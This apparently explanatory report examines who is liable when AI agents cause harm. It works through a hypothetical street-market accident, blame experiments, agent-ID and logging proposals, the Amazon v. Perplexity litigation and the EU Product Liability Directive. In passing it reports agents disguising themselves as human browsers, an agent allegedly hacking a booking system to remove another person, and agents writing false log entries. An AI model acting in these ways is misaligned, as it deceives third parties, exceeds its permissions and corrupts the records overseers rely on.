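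The reversed story is the closest these experiments come to an agent hiring a worker, and its result is unfavorable to workers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame lands on the human closest to a machine's failure. The comparison with Ana's workers is inexact because the person in the story knew that hacking was wrong. The worker who hung the canopy did not know that a generator would be running underneath, and a jury might well forgive that.

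Ratings on separate scales can all be high, but a jury dividing fault must assign percentages that add up to 100, and it cannot assign any to the software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where the AI's share goes. They taught 199 Americans the basic tests for negligence and had each judge two of four fictional incidents, which included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a loss of data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot bear fault and asked them to redo the division.

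About 36 per cent of participants had given the AI some of the blame. When they had to reassign it, the blame went to the victim or the user, and not only to the company, in 27 to 73 per cent of those cases, depending on how the researchers counted. That range is too wide to say how common the shift is, but even the lowest figure is hard to dismiss.

The visitor, who only walked past a stall, probably faces little risk of being assigned fault. Ana faces more. A juror might assign 30 per cent of the fault to the software, 40 to the firm and 30 to Ana, then, when told that software doesn't count, split its share equally between the firm and Ana. Ana's share would rise to 45 per cent. In a state where defendants owe only their own shares, the visitor would then depend on Ana, a sole trader, for $180,000 of the $400,000 instead of $120,000. A few states, including Maryland, bar victims from any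 compensation if they were even slightly at fault, so a juror there who moved one point to the visitor could defeat the claim.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people adjust their percentages of fault when they learn how those percentages affect compensation. They taught some participants a rule under which compensation changes sharply at a threshold, such as one that denies it to a victim who is at least half at fault, and showed them the money changing on screen as they typed. Very few moved anyone's percentage across the threshold. Those who did gave other reasons, without mentioning the rule.

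Real jurors seem to behave differently from survey participants. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 per cent of the fault in states where doing so ends the claim. The states differ in many other ways that might explain this. But real jurors have met the injured person, which may influence them more than a calculator influences someone answering a survey.

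The results of the two blame experiments also seem to conflict on how much people blame AI. Carro and Lagnado's participants usually blamed it more than the user, while nearly two-thirds of Nguyen and colleagues' participants assigned it no fault. This is probably because Carro and Lagnado's participants gave an opinion about blame, while Nguyen and colleagues' participants had just had a lesson in negligence and were looking for legal fault. If so, a judge's instructions could greatly influence how jurors treat AI.

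Nguyen and colleagues propose making companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI jointly and severally liable, so that shifting blame to a poor defendant would not reduce what the victim collects. If Ana had been careless, this would help the visitor at her expense. Their experiment did not test whether people would think that fair.

### What commercial agents disclose

The log and blame experiments both begin with a known set of participants. In practice, somebody has to notice that an agent was involved and find out whose it was. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, covers this for 30 prominent agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers.

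For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that it is an AI. Only seven had published technical details, such as stable network addresses, that let a website confirm which agent is visiting. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the public documents did not make clear whether even a customer could inspect a record of each run, and an outsider like the visitor would find out less than a customer.

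The index records what developers document, which may differ from what their agents do. An agent without a disclosure policy might still admit to being an AI if asked. The index also leaves out agents that hobbyists run from home, such as the one that wrote about Scott Shambaugh, and these seem less likely to identify themselves. The figures are therefore a rough guide to well-documented agents.

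Tests of behaviour are harder to interpret. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, set up new sites that told bots to stay away. It then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, about their contents and got detailed answers. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of sending bots disguised as Chrome browsers. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Both companies had technical records, yet they still disagreed publicly about whose software had been visiting. The visitor's lawyer would be in a much weaker position, trying to identify the second agent from whatever the firm happened to store.

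### Agents that belong to different people

The second agent at the market is also hard to trace, but because its messages are in somebody else's files. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a broken attribution chain. Each organisation can log its own agents, but nobody can join the logs unless the organisations have agreed in advance how to do it.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a simple case in which one agent passes a task to another, which uses an outside tool to fetch sensitive data. The log records that the second agent made the request but not who started the job, so an investigator would wrongly stop at the second agent. The paper describes tracing the real cause through such chains as largely an open problem.

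*How Far Does the Poison Travel* (2026) suggests that better records would make it much easier to identify the agent that caused a problem. It tests simulated attacks on agents that communicate through three protocols, or shared rules for exchanging messages. When investigators had only the records the protocols keep by default, they scored 29.7 per cent at identifying the problem agent, on a measure that penalises both missed culprits and false accusations. With a fuller record of who received what, who first acted on it and what followed, the score was 95.5 per cent.

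That is the largest improvement in any of these studies, and it came from better records, not from a more capable reader of those records. It also depended on a single system that collected evidence from every agent involved. Competing companies, or an operator who prefers to stay anonymous, would have little reason to take part in such a system. The designs for agent IDs and shared logs try to address this problem.

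No published experiment seems to have tested the whole problem at once. In the log studies, the agents normally belong to one research team and hire nobody. Köbis and colleagues used paid human agents, but each worked for one person and knew what that person wanted. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors reached a legal finding, but they got the facts in a paragraph, and the case had no disputed log, hired worker or missing operator.

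An experiment on the market would be fairly cheap. Researchers could have agents from two owners set up stalls in a car park, with an unplugged generator and workers from a freelance site, and then delete one owner's records. A group of experts would get the remaining log and report what they thought had happened. Several panels of mock jurors would then hear different experts and decide who should pay. The 289 logs studied by In and colleagues took about 346 hours of expert time, so cost is probably not what has kept researchers from running the experiment.

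## Proposals to identify agents and log what they do

The log experiments assume that somebody kept the log and that everybody knows whose agents are in it, which is not the case at Ana's market. Most proposals for fixing this would give each agent an agent ID, a verifiable label that ties the agent, or one run of it, to information about it and to an accountable person. They would also require somebody to record what each agent received, sent and did.

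### Four things an ID can name

People use "agent ID" for quite different labels, depending on what the label names.

| What the ID names | At the market | What the visitor gets |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The AI model inside the firm's agent | A developer, who is a long way from the accident |
| The running instance | The sub-agent that sent the canopy instruction | The right place to look in a log, but nobody to sue |
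| The operator | The firm | A defendant with an address and probably money |
| The person it acts for | Ana | A defendant with an address and few assets |

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently because the users gave different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of the sessions. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to find its maintenance history.

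The proposed ID consists of a unique identifier and a set of attributes, which are facts about the instance or links to them. Under the proposal, the company running the system would include a description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The ID would include the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company uses AI to run critical infrastructure.

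For a short-lived network, the links between parent and child instances matter most. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts several sub-agents, possibly with different companies, and each gives its ID to a telephone service, which stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police take the IDs from the call records, ask the companies for their logs, and follow the parent links to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save the police time, since the police could also trace network addresses. A user can also easily avoid the links by copying the text of one session into a new one, which the company may not connect to the first.

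Identifying an agent's session is not enough to establish whom to sue. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate step, called identity binding, in which somebody checks who a person or company is and then ties that identity to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only for good reason, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. An agent could also be tied to several identities, such as those of the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and their company.

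What a log can contain depends on who keeps it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the company running an agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to store them all, to protect users' privacy. The provider of a tool sees only how the agent uses that tool. At the market, the firm could have logged every message its agents sent and received, while the platform that supplied the workers has only the job offers and the messages to those two people.

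According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), software has an advantage over human agents here because its makers can design it to record its own activity in detail. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Chen and colleagues' experiments support including the instructions, since attribution got worse without them. But the record would identify no one beyond the developer, the least useful of the four names to the visitor.

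### Signing permission over to an agent

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody has changed it since. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) use signatures to connect an agent to a human. They build on the technology behind "sign in with Google" buttons, which already lets people grant limited permission. For example, a traveller can let a calendar app read an airline booking without sharing the airline password.

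Their design uses three files called tokens. Ana would log in with an identity provider, such as Google, which signs an ID token containing information about her. She would register the agent with the same provider, and an agent token would hold its identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits. Ana would then sign a delegation token that lists what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to cancel it. The delegation token also contains a fingerprint of each of the other two tokens, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A service that receives the tokens can check that Ana is a real customer of the provider, that this is her agent, and that she allowed what it is trying to do.

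Deciding what the permission should cover is harder. Ana wants to write "put on a street market", but computers enforce rules like "may spend up to $6,000 from this account". South and colleagues think ordinary language is too ambiguous to rely on alone, so they would restrict which accounts, files and websites an agent can reach. A language model could translate Ana's request into such rules and show them to her for approval. They admit that she might miss a mistake in the translation, and that people stop reading approval requests when they get too many.

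Such rules would not have saved the visitor, because the agent was allowed to hire both workers and use the whole street. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes Bounded Agents, a system that records the session's history and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. This is closer to what the market needed, but it would have helped only if someone had already prohibited putting a canopy over a running generator.

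When one agent passes work to another, the receiving agent restates the permission in precise terms. In South and colleagues' example, Alice is a project management agent and Bob is an accounting agent. Alice forwards a request for financial data along with a description of what the user allowed. Bob replies that it interprets this as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the system logs the reply for Alice or the user to approve. If all goes well, Bob never gets more permission than Alice had.

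Identifying agents is much easier inside one company than between several. Agents often log in as the user, so the service cannot tell that software is involved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name the user and the agent separately. Existing standards can handle this for a single handoff. But according to *AI Identity* (2026), when one agent hands work to a second, which hands it to a third, no commercially ready standard lets every service on the way check the chain back to the human who started it.

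Cancelling permission is similarly complicated, because two users may share an agent further down the chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a method that cancels one link at a time, so a shared agent keeps its access as long as someone else still independently authorises it.

### The canopy instruction, link by link

If everyone at the market had used a system like this, five signed records would connect the message about the canopy to a named person.

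| Record | Who signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An identity provider | This account belongs to Ana, at this address |
| Agent | The firm | Instance 4471 is a copy of the firm's agent, running on a named model |
| Permission | Ana | Instance 4471 may arrange a market on Saturday, hire people and spend up to $6,000, until noon on Sunday |
| Sub-agent permission | Instance 4471 | Sub-agent 4471-3 may position equipment and message workers, until midnight on Saturday |
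| Instruction | Sub-agent 4471-3 | Hang the canopy over bay 6 |

The firm signs the agent record here because the visitor needs the firm's name as well as Ana's. In South and colleagues' design, the user registers the agent, so a chain that follows it strictly might lead only to Ana.

The visitor's lawyer would start with the message on the worker's phone. Its signature matches sub-agent 4471-3, which had permission from instance 4471. That instance ran at the firm and acted for Ana, so the lawyer can name both as defendants without an admission from either. If the other worker's message about the generator also leads back to instance 4471, the lawyer can show that a single job put both objects in the same place.

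If the sub-agent permission is missing, the lawyer still has a genuine message from something called 4471-3 and can still prove that Ana asked the firm's agent for a market, but no record connects the two. Current standards handle this kind of permission worst. The firm can say that the second agent sent the message, or that an impostor chose a similar name. Ana can say that she never allowed it. Even with four authentic records left, the visitor would have to prove by other means whose software chose bay 6. Losing Ana's permission instead would do less damage, since the message would still lead to the firm.

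Sub-agent 4471-3 may have chosen bay 6 only because the second agent told it that bay 4 was taken. In that case, even if every record in the table were intact, the visitor would need another chain of records from that message to the second agent's operator, and there isn't one if the operator never enrolled. The visitor would at least learn that the firm's agent had acted on a message from an unidentified agent, which is useful evidence against the firm.

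### Standards in late 2026

Companies and standards bodies are quickly building parts of what these proposals call for. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which agents use to message each other, both have published specifications, and Microsoft offers a product for managing agents' identities inside a company. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, object that such tools can show only that an agent exists and was technically authorised to access something, not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority.

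In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Srinivasan reports that identity and authentication are among its core priorities, and that NIST has a concept paper on adapting existing identity standards to agents. A concept paper describes a possible project and invites comments, so any standard would come later. Companies generally don't have to follow NIST's standards unless a law or contract requires it.

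Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, the first government framework specifically about agents. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit what their agents can do and to keep humans meaningfully accountable for them, but it gives an injured outsider no new right to sue.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, has a group working on signatures that bots can attach to their requests, so websites can check which company's bot is visiting. Its draft on agent identity was still at an early stage in April 2026, according to *AI Identity*. Work on logs is a little further along. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published common conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls, which would make it easier to combine logs from different companies.

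Payment companies have a strong reason to identify the person behind an agent, because they need to know whom to charge. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a "mandate". A user who is present signs for a particular basket at a particular price, while one who is away signs in advance the conditions under which the agent may buy. Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes for recognising agents. At the market, a mandate could prove that Ana agreed to pay for a generator. It would not record where the generator went, because no payment depended on that.

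### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it is working. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, a person or organisation that uses the system professionally.

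These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

Ana's agent might be high-risk because it hired two people, and the list covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people for work. The firm would argue that it sells a general assistant, not a recruitment tool, and that giving a job to the first person who accepts it involves no selection. If the firm lost that argument, it could no longer delete everything the next morning. Ana would be a deployer because she used the agent for her business, but she has no logs under her control to keep.

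Even then the logs might not contain what the visitor needs. The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, and it does not require an entry for each handoff between agents. Regulators can ask the provider for its logs, but the three articles do not give a victim the right to see them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Websites have their own reasons for wanting agents to identify themselves. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over an assistant in its Comet browser that can shop on Amazon for a customer. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

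Jones Day (2026) describes the first ruling, in which Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" in March 2026 that Perplexity had broken the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's equivalent by continuing to enter Amazon's systems after Amazon told it to stop. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in those systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. She relied on an earlier case against Power Ventures, a company that kept using Facebook with Facebook users' permission after Facebook had objected.

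The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal and set it aside on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the judges' view, the customer who gives the assistant a task "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. The opinion, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes, describes an assistant that sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back on where to go next. The assistant cannot work entirely on its own. Ropes & Gray (2026) note that the holding is limited to those facts.

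On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)), and the case returned to the lower court.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that conflicted with evidence from its own servers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, partly because Muse does not identify itself while browsing. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

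The courts have therefore not decided whether a shopping agent must announce itself. But the Ninth Circuit's reasoning and Amazon's new argument both suggest that the customer is responsible, which would favor the firm. If the customer is the one who enters the site and accepted its conditions, then Ana is in breach when the firm's agent shops for her in disguise, even if she did not know it would.

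The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on a user who directs the software, so a court could rule differently on an agent that works for hours on the firm's own servers while Ana is asleep. The ruling probably gives OpenAI little help with the claims over Hugging Face under California's anti-hacking law, because no outside customer had directed those agents.

### Objections and how well the replies work

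An operator who expects trouble will not enrol voluntarily, so *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that the services agents need could require IDs. Banks could require one for large payments, and telephone companies and platforms for hiring workers could slow down or restrict agents without one. Hiring platforms are a sensible place to check because agents need people for physical work, such as hanging a canopy. For hobbyists who run agents at home, the paper suggests a model like Let's Encrypt, a service that made it easy for any website to get a security certificate.

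But a platform can ask for an agent's ID only if it realises that the customer is software, and agents have become much better at passing for people since 2024. The second agent dealt with the firm's agent directly, so it may never have used a service that checks IDs. The firm would then have to check IDs itself and refuse agents it could not identify, which would currently cut it off from many it might want to deal with. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them, so early adopters take on the burden and get few of the benefits.

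Enrolled agents can carry somebody else's ID. If a thief copied Ana's key and ran a market in her name, every record in the chain would check out and lead to her, even though she knew nothing about it. Chan and colleagues warn of false accusations against users who lack the expertise to point out flaws in the system, and say an ID should not be the only evidence against anyone. Expiry dates and cancellation limit how long a stolen permission works, but they do little for a victim who has not noticed the theft. People may also lend their IDs, though they risk a bad record by doing so, or use them to buy things for others, as adults sometimes buy alcohol for minors.

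Loss of privacy is a more serious drawback, because a system that can always identify the person behind an agent can also be used to identify a whistleblower. South and colleagues add that an identity provider that handles every login could build a profile of everything a person's agents do. They discuss using a different pseudonym with each service, and credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs, so that an agent could prove that a real person is behind it without identifying them.

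An intermediary that held the names and released them on a judge's order would be enough for the visitor. The process would work like a John Doe suit but be more likely to produce a real name, and judges could keep the existing protection for anonymous speech. The intermediary would also be an attractive target for hackers and for governments that wanted the list for other purposes.

Whoever decides which IDs are accepted has power over everyone else's agents. Amazon's dispute with Meta gives companies a reason to keep their agents disguised, since Muse would be even easier to block if it identified itself. The Ninth Circuit raised a similar concern when it wrote that banning Perplexity's assistant "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)). Amazon replies that other intermediaries, such as food delivery apps, have to respect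 the decisions of the businesses they order from. That is a fair point about Amazon's right to choose, but if large sites refuse agents that identify themselves, a rule requiring identification will mostly help those sites.

Private certifiers also have a poor record. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them. One researcher found that the websites TrustARC certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

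Blycha and colleagues propose an independent legal registry that would tie every agent to one or more legal persons. Organisations would admit only registered agents. Shops and technology companies would no longer decide which agents to admit, but a mistake by the registry would shut an agent out almost everywhere. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits, so the second agent's operator is a problem for this proposal too.

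The firm that writes and stores the log is also the most likely defendant. South and colleagues suggest that companies selling AI models could act as identity providers for their own users, in which case the same company might also be vouching for the agent. Records held by others offer some protection. The hiring platform has the workers' instructions, the card company has the payments and the generator's supplier has the order, but none of them has the messages between the two agents.

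A shared ledger could fill that gap. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that selected facts, such as permissions and task commitments, be recorded on a blockchain, where no single company can quietly change them. They accept that a blockchain cannot be used to verify whether an agent's reasoning was sound or its information true. If an agent wrote a false entry, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July, the blockchain would preserve it.

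A cheaper version would keep the log at the firm and deposit only its fingerprint with an outsider every hour. If the firm later edited the log, it would no longer match the fingerprint. If the firm deleted the log, the fingerprint would still prove that it had existed, which could help persuade a judge that the firm should explain why it is missing.

Six months is a short time to keep a log, because an injured person generally has two years to sue in California and three in England. Text is cheap to store, but European data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Chan and colleagues point to banks, which already have to keep records for set periods.

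A sensible compromise would be to keep the signed records and the instructions to workers for as long as anyone could sue, and delete the rest sooner. In the canopy case, the kept records would fill about a page. The visitor could learn from them whom to sue, but perhaps not why the sub-agent chose bay 6.

### What a complete record would not give the visitor

Even with all the evidence, including the full log and the name of the second agent's operator, the visitor must still prove that one of these people owed a duty and broke it. Ana's signature proves that she let an agent arrange a market, which is not careless in itself. If anything, a permission with a spending limit and an expiry time makes her look careful.

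Agent IDs could gradually change what counts as reasonable care. Once most agents carry them, a judge may well think it careless to take instructions from an agent without one. The duty would still come from the law of negligence. Where that law imposed no duty, even a perfect ID would identify the people involved without making them liable.

Many of these designs trace an agent's actions to the human who delegated the task. At the market that is Ana, who controlled and owns very little. A firm could comply with a rule that every agent must have an accountable person by naming its customer. South and colleagues hope that verifiable permission will reduce disputes about whether an agent had authority, and the firm would benefit from proof that Ana authorised the job. A rule meant to help victims would have to require the operator's name on every ID as well.

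Identifying an operator also does not ensure that the operator can pay for the harm. The second agent's operator might be a student, or a company registered last week with $100 in the bank. Number plates help people injured by cars partly because the law usually requires drivers to have insurance. Chan and colleagues mention that an agent might be tied to an insurer as well as a user, but an ID does not make anyone buy insurance.

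## Liability statutes and bills that reach past a single firm

Even if the visitor learns a name from an agent ID, they still have to prove that the person behind the agent was careless. Legislators can remove that requirement. The European Union did so for defective products in 1985, and from 9 December 2026 new rules extend this to software, including AI agents. The United States has no such federal law, although members of Congress have drafted several bills.

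### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving fault. Lawyers argued about whether software was a product under the 1985 rules, but the new definition lists it. The full text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), includes recitals, which are introductory paragraphs that explain the directive's purpose and help judges interpret it. They make clear that software is a product even if customers only use it over the internet for a monthly fee.

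Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Judges must consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after it is sold and how other products that people will foreseeably connect to it may affect it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The maker of Matthias's adaptive lift would have to pay for a passenger's broken leg even though nobody could have predicted what the lift did, but not for the executive's missed meeting, because the Directive does not cover purely financial losses.

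The Directive also provides a list of other companies to sue if the manufacturer is out of reach.

| Who | When they are liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a firm that sells the product under its own name | Whenever the product is defective |
| Maker of a defective component | If the manufacturer built the component in, or agreed to this, and it made the product defective |
| Importer, and the manufacturer's authorised representative | If the manufacturer is based outside the EU |
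| Fulfilment company, which does at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
| Distributor | If nobody above can be found in the EU and the distributor fails to name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request |
| Online platform where consumers buy from traders | On the same terms as a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, was the seller |

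Amazon stored and delivered a television remote whose battery injured a child in Texas, and it won the lawsuit because it had never owned the remote. Under the Directive, a fulfilment company can be liable even if it never owned the product, so the child's family could have sued a company in Amazon's position if the seller had no importer or representative in the EU.

Under the Directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A company cannot reduce what it owes by showing that an outsider's act also contributed, or by limiting its liability in a contract. If nobody is liable, or the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, a country may, but need not, compensate victims through its own scheme, preferably without public money.

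### Disclosure and presumptions

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive helps them get evidence. If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, though the court can limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the evidence to be presented clearly, and the recitals mention documents that the defendant has to compile specially. A defendant may therefore have to do more than hand over 70,000 agent messages.

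Courts must also presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them. They must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose its evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, they must presume that the defect caused the damage.

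A more flexible rule applies when the defendant has disclosed its evidence but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals give the example of a victim who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, and say that the victim need not prove how difficult that would be.

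### The street market in Hamburg

Suppose Ana holds the same market in Hamburg in 2027, with an agent the firm launched that January. The firm developed the agent and sells it under its own name, so it is the manufacturer. The company behind the underlying AI model made a component, and it could owe the whole loss too if the model was defective. Ana only used the software and the workers only followed instructions, so the visitor would have to prove they were careless, as before. The hiring platform supplied no product.

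The Directive therefore makes the firm much easier to hold liable. In a negligence case, the firm could win by showing that it had taken every reasonable precaution. Under the Directive that would be no defence, and the visitor would need to show only that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Software that arranges equipment at a public event and lets a canopy go over a running generator is probably less safe than that.

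The visitor's worst problem was that nobody could say whether the firm's software or the second agent had chosen the positions. That now matters less. If the firm's agent accepted a position from an unknown agent without checking what else was there, that failure may itself be the defect, since courts must consider the foreseeable effect of connected products. The missing operator's mistakes would not reduce the firm's liability. On the earlier figures, the firm would owe all $400,000, compared with the $120,000 the visitor collected under several liability when the jury blamed half of the accident on that operator.

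However, the firm is not liable for defects in the second agent itself, because under the recitals, merely making a connection technically possible does not count as agreeing to it. If the second agent had messaged both workers directly, the visitor might be unable to blame the firm's product.

The deleted log is still a problem, because a court can order the firm to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a firm that wipes its records every morning has none. Under the recitals, a product that cannot keep logs is presumed defective if the law required it to keep them, but the EU AI Act requires logs only from high-risk systems, and not before December 2027. The visitor would probably have to use the rule for cases where proof is excessively difficult and persuade the judge that a defect was likely. That is easier than proving what each agent did, and the judge might well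 be unsympathetic to a firm that has no log and has not disproved anything.

The firm's best defence may be that information hurt the visitor, and that information is not a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The firm could argue that its agent also only wrote a message, and that a person then chose to hang the canopy.

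The visitor could reply that the advice had nothing to do with the newspaper as a physical object, whereas Ana paid for software to decide where things went. The recitals exclude the content of files such as e-books, but an instruction that an agent works out for one worker is not much like an e-book. The visitor seems to have the better argument, but a court will have to settle the question.

The firm could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the firm knew, and the danger of running a generator under a cover has long been known. Finland does not allow the defence at all.

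The time limit for suing would be less of a worry for the visitor. The three-year period starts only when the victim knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company, though claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market. If the fumes had also poisoned the worker who hung the canopy, the worker could sue the firm on the same terms, regardless of who employed them.

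### What the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. Only people can claim, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. PocketOS could not have claimed for its lost database either, because it is a company and the database was for business.

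The Directive's biggest omission for AI agents is financial loss, since many agents mainly spend money and make bookings. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. The Directive would not change that, because it makes a firm that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries but not for lost money. In Australia, a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Neither the person who lost the place nor the owner of the handbag brand whose goods Ana's agent had copied would get anything under the Directive.

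It also excludes services, unless a product needs them to work. If human planners at an events company had put the canopy over the generator, the visitor would have to prove that the planners were careless, whereas the firm is liable without fault when software makes the same mistake. That difference is defensible because a human planner can explain the decision in court, but it means that companies take on stricter liability when they replace staff with agents.

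The Directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for the software's defects. But if the second agent's operator was a hobbyist running free software at home, the visitor could not sue that operator under the Directive, even after identifying them.

The Directive also applies only to products that reach the market or first come into commercial use after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which left products released that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, and the EU corrected it in May. An agent that went on sale in the summer of 2026 stays under the old rules until it is substantially modified, which can happen through an update or the system's own continuous learning. Firms replace the models inside their agents every few months,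 so lawyers will probably often dispute which upgrades are substantial modifications.

### Countries that have implemented it

Member states have until 9 December to write the Directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's government had not submitted its draft to parliament as a bill by 4 December.

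As with the Platform Work Directive, victims generally have to wait for the national law before they can sue a company. If Ana's market were in Vienna instead of Hamburg, the visitor might have to rely on a 1988 statute that defines products as physical goods and energy. Judges must read national law in line with a directive where the national wording allows, but "physical" is hard to read as including software.

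Countries may not make the rules stricter or looser, apart from a few permitted choices, but Reed Smith notes that some national drafts may do so. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language to describe cases where proof is excessively difficult, which could make it easier for victims to benefit from the presumptions. Courts may have to decide whether that is allowed.

### The "commercial and technological unit"

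An earlier proposal would have gone further. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), by an expert group that advised the European Commission, proposed joint and several liability for companies that cooperate to supply different parts of one "commercial and technological unit" if a victim can prove that one of the parts caused the loss but not which one. One of its examples was a smart-home alarm that depends on products and installation work from several companies and fails during a burglary.

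The group suggested looking at whether the companies marketed the parts together, how much the parts depended on each other technically, and how exclusive the combination was. It also proposed that if a company failed to keep logs or give the victim access to them, courts should presume whatever the logs would have helped the victim prove.

The Directive's joint liability applies only to companies that are each already liable. The expert group's rule would help a victim who cannot establish that each company is liable. It resembles the rule in *Summers v. Tice*, but both hunters in that case had been careless, whereas under the group's rule a company whose part worked perfectly might have to pay. The group justified this by arguing that the companies had chosen to work together and knew far more than the victim about how the parts fitted.

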